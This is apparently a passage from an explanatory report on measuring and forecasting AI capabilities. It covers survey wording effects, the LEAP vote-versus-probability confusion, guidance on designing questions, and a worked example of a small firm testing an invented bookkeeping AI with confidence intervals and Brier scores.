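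Sandkühler and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations, unlike the one about tasks, followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Respondents who had just pictured a surgeon at work may have given a later date. They may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or taken that question to be about when employers would *use* the machines, despite instructions not to. The two questions differed in all these ways at once, so the survey can't show which differences mattered.

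The researchers also answered a less direct question, about what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. At a constant rate of progress, their answers imply a median of 19 more years. This is much closer to the combined answer for every task (24 years) than to the one for every occupation (93 years), but it doesn't show that the earlier date is right.

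People who cite such surveys can misstate the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rightly uses the 69-year gap to warn about wording. But it says the question about tasks asked when machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey set a much higher standard, which required machines to do every task better than people and at lower cost.

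Changing the wording of a question can shift the answers a lot or hardly at all. Half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example in the definition, and their answers were about the same as everyone else's. But in a study cited by Sandkühler and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe were nearly a million times lower when the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples. Wording may affect AI researchers less, because more of them have thought about the subject and are used to numbers.

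Respondents also make mistakes with numbers. In the 2023 survey, 196 of the 2,778 researchers gave lower probabilities for later deadlines, which is inconsistent because anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. An online form could flag such answers before the respondent moves on.

A repeated survey should keep the same format, because a change in format may look like a change in opinion. A new survey can give each of two wordings to a random half of the respondents and publish both results. For abilities that are a year or so away, it is usually better to ask forecasters to predict the score on a named test on a fixed date, as AI Digest did in the survey that Epoch AI checked. This leaves little doubt about what they are predicting.

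### When a forecast of votes becomes a probability

Everyone saw the same question in LEAP's first survey, but the answers could still be misread. The question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

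The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the one in between. In their November 2025 working paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario.

A forecast of votes is not a probability, because it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers' announcement of the project, gives the example of two people who expect 30% of the panellists to choose the slow scenario. One is 51% sure of this and the other is 99% sure, but both should answer 30%.

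titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, developed this objection in December 2025, after another user, Yarrow Bouchard, had spotted the mistake. The post distinguishes three questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks that the panel is fallible, with a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress has been rapid and a 20% chance if it has not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

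0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

To adapt the example to shares of the panel, suppose that 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% would do so otherwise. The same expert should then give these answers:

| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel as a whole to choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of panellists will choose "rapid"? | 36% or 20%, depending on the scoring rule |

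The best answer to the last question depends on the scoring, because the expert expects a share of either 90% or 20% but has to give a single number. If the organisers penalise the square of the error, as LEAP does, the best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities. If they penalise the absolute error, the best answer is the more likely share.

titotal doubts that many respondents worked this out. With its scenarios, the question took up three and a half pages, and nothing at the end reminded readers what they were estimating. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said that he had misread it. The organisers seem to have had trouble too, since a footnote in their paper described the question as asking for a probability.

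The organisers corrected the paper and the announcement. The paper now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

They also explained that they had asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast. The panel's vote will be a definite number, which lets the organisers reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, added that a stubborn panellist might call progress rapid whatever happened, but could still give a useful forecast of what the others would say. He also said that the paper's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, and that the question about votes was one of 18.

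These are good reasons to include a question that organisers can score, but its answer still isn't a probability. A forecast that half the panel will choose "rapid" could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks panellists will answer at random.

How much the mistake matters depends on how respondents understood the question. If most of them gave the chance of rapid progress, the original report was right by accident. But if they all reasoned like the expert in the example, an answer of 23% would mean they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance, since (0.23 − 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 0.04. The data can't show which is closer to the truth.

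titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question about the panel's choice, which the organisers could score. The extra question would take up a little more of the respondents' time, but would show both what they believe and how far they trust the panel.

Bouchard raised another problem in a comment on the post. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes, which many people would not expect by 2030. This scenario was the lowest of the three options, so calling it "slow" may have led respondents to treat it as the least that could happen. A fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves would have avoided this.

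### Writing a better question

"Can AI do bookkeeping?" can be turned into a question with a definite answer. In this version, Ledger 3 is an invented AI system:

> Ledger 3 gets one try at each of 100 bank reconciliations, drawn at random from this firm's work last quarter. It can open the client's files, use the accounting software, and spend up to $50 per job. How many of the 100 would at least two of three accountants accept without changes? Give your best estimate, a low number that you think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high number that you think it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

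Researchers have tested few of the choices behind such a question directly. Most of them rest on mistakes that people made without them.

**A question should name the system and its conditions.** Otherwise, judges may picture different systems, as the OECD's researchers did. The OECD also allowed a year for adapting a system, which caused further disagreement. AI Impacts' survey similarly counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could make AI do it in less than a year. A question about present ability should leave out any such period. It should also describe the system neutrally, because Morabito and colleagues showed in a randomised experiment that a flattering description raises people's opinion of a model. Nobody seems to have tested in a similar experiment whether naming the conditions makes estimates more accurate.

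**Showing real cases**
A judge who sees a few real reconciliations, with their bank statements and missing receipts, can notice steps that a one-line description leaves out. The cases should be a random sample, since hand-picked examples can mislead as much as a company's demonstration video. The OECD gave its mathematics specialists example questions but changed the rest of the instructions at the same time, so the effect of the examples is unknown. It had asked its earlier raters which parts of a question AI could do when AI couldn't do the whole question. This is worth copying, because a firm may be able to give AI part of a job.

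**Questions should measure ability and confidence separately.** The OECD's scale mixed the two. The question about Ledger 3 asks for a number of successes and then for a range, which shows how sure the judge is. LEAP's questions use the same kind of range, which let Murphy and colleagues calculate that 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. They could not have separated the two with only one number from each person. Ranges make the answers more informative, but this is not evidence that the answers are more accurate.

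**Letting judges use the current model first.** A few months before AI matched a team of virologists, biosecurity experts expected this to happen after 2030. Some of them might have given an earlier date after an afternoon with the newest model. But experience helps only if people find out how well the AI did. People in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues were able to improve their estimates because they got this feedback. The programmers in METR's trial didn't get it and kept overrating the AI's help. A judge should therefore try the model on about ten random cases and see the correct answers. Whether this improves forecasts of a current model is still untested.

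**Questions should include the latest scores, with their dates.** An old figure can mislead a whole panel. LEAP told respondents that generative AI assisted 2% of US working hours in 2024, based on an early version of a study. According to Murphy and colleagues, a later version put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists typically forecast about 4% for the end of 2025, so they expected use to double but may only have predicted the level it had already reached in 2024. One bad number is less likely to set everyone's starting point if the question gives several recent scores and says who measured them and how. This advice also rests on examples, not an experiment.

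**Some questions should have answers the researchers already know.** These questions show which judges are well calibrated, and analysts in other fields have long used similar ones to decide how much weight to give each expert. For AI, the answers should come from unpublished test results. Otherwise, the questions will measure how closely judges follow the news.

**A survey works better when it asks each group about the part it can judge.** Bookkeepers can say which jobs matter and what a mistake would cost. Accountants can grade the results. AI researchers can choose the tools and settings that give the system a fair chance, and forecasters can estimate how soon systems will score higher. If a survey asks every group the same question, some people will be guessing at half of the answer.

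It helps to test a question on a few people first. AI Impacts tested its new questions in several rounds of interviews, mostly with computer science students. If LEAP's organisers had asked a few people to explain its scenario question in their own words, they might have noticed the confusion between votes and probabilities before the survey went out. Once a question works, repeating it in the same words shows how opinions change. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in LEAP's eighth survey, when it again asked how AI would affect society by 2040.

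### A small firm's bookkeeping

Suppose a 12-person firm that does the books for local shops and restaurants wants to know whether Ledger 3 can take over its monthly bank reconciliations. All the figures in this example are invented.

The firm starts with a list of last quarter's 600 reconciliations and has a computer pick 30 at random. The firm keeps the awkward ones in the sample, including a restaurant that lost a week of receipts. An employee removes the finished reconciliations from the files, because a system that can open them could copy the answers. The partners write down the standard: the balances must agree, the system must mark every unexplained difference, and an accountant must be willing to sign the result without changing it. If a document is missing, asking for it counts as correct.

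Before the test, the firm asks four groups of people how many of the jobs Ledger 3 will pass. Each person also gives a probability for every job.

Ledger 3 then gets one try at each reconciliation. Its work is mixed with the 30 reconciliations that the firm's own staff did, all in the same layout. Three accountants from outside the firm grade them without knowing who did which, and the majority decides. If the accountants failed many of the staff's reconciliations too, the standard would be stricter than the one the firm normally meets. The accountants also record how often they disagree, since even experienced graders often do.

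Ledger 3 passes 21 of the 30 jobs, or 70%. Another 30 jobs would probably have given a slightly different result, so the firm calculates a 95% confidence interval. Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples, uses the pass rate *p*, the number of jobs *n* and *z* = 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 30, this gives (0.764 ± 0.176) / 1.128, or about 52% to 83%. More jobs would narrow the interval, but with diminishing returns:

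| Jobs tested | Passes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 30 | 21 | 52% to 83% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 300 | 210 | 65% to 75% |

The formula treats the jobs as independent. If all 30 came from three clients, one client's odd filing system could cause several failures at once, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

Thirty jobs are enough if the firm would make the same decision anywhere in the interval. Suppose an employee takes 60 minutes to do a reconciliation and 20 to check Ledger 3's version, and redoes every job that fails. At a pass rate of 70%, the average job takes 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes. At 52% it takes about 49 minutes, and at 83% about 30. All three are under an hour, so Ledger 3 saves time even at the low end, provided the employee catches the failures.

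The test is much less informative about rare, costly errors. Even if none of the 30 jobs contained an error that would cost a client thousands of dollars, the true rate of such errors could be almost 10%. A system with that rate would still complete 30 jobs without one about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰). The firm should keep checking for costly errors, or test many more jobs before it stops.

The firm can now compare the result with the estimates it collected. These are invented too and don't show which group is really better:

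| | Estimate | Signed error | Range of the error, given the interval | Brier score if they gave every job the same probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | 90% | +20 points | +7 to +38 | 0.25 |
| Bookkeepers | 40% | −30 points | −43 to −12 | 0.30 |
| AI researchers | 85% | +15 points | +2 to +33 | 0.23 |
| Superforecasters | 60% | −10 points | −23 to +8 | 0.22 |

The superforecasters' estimate lies inside the interval, so it may be the system's true pass rate. The AI researchers were probably too optimistic, but by barely enough for a test of this size to detect.

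The probabilities for individual jobs could reverse this order. Someone who gave every job 70% would have a Brier score of 0.21, and only a judge with some idea of which jobs would fail can do better. Suppose every bookkeeper gave 55% to each job that passed and 5% to each that failed. Their overall estimate would still be 40%, but their Brier score would be 0.14, the best of the four groups. They would be the right people to decide which jobs to give the system, even though they were far too pessimistic about it overall.

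The firm should write down the result with its conditions and an expiry date. For example, it could write, "In December 2026, Ledger 3 passed 21 of 30 random bank reconciliations on one try each, with up to $50 of computation per job. This result expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if we change the model, the software or the kind of client we serve." Three months is a judgement call, based on how quickly scores on Mercor's accounting benchmark seem to have risen in 2026.

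To update its answer for the next model, the firm can run that model on the same 30 jobs, as long as it has kept them private so that no model has trained on them. Suppose the new model passes 26, succeeding on six jobs that Ledger 3 failed and failing one that Ledger 3 passed. If the two models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that passed each of those seven jobs, and a split of 6–1 or 7–0 in either model's favour would happen 12.5% of the time. The new model is probably better, but the firm would need to test both on new jobs to be sure.
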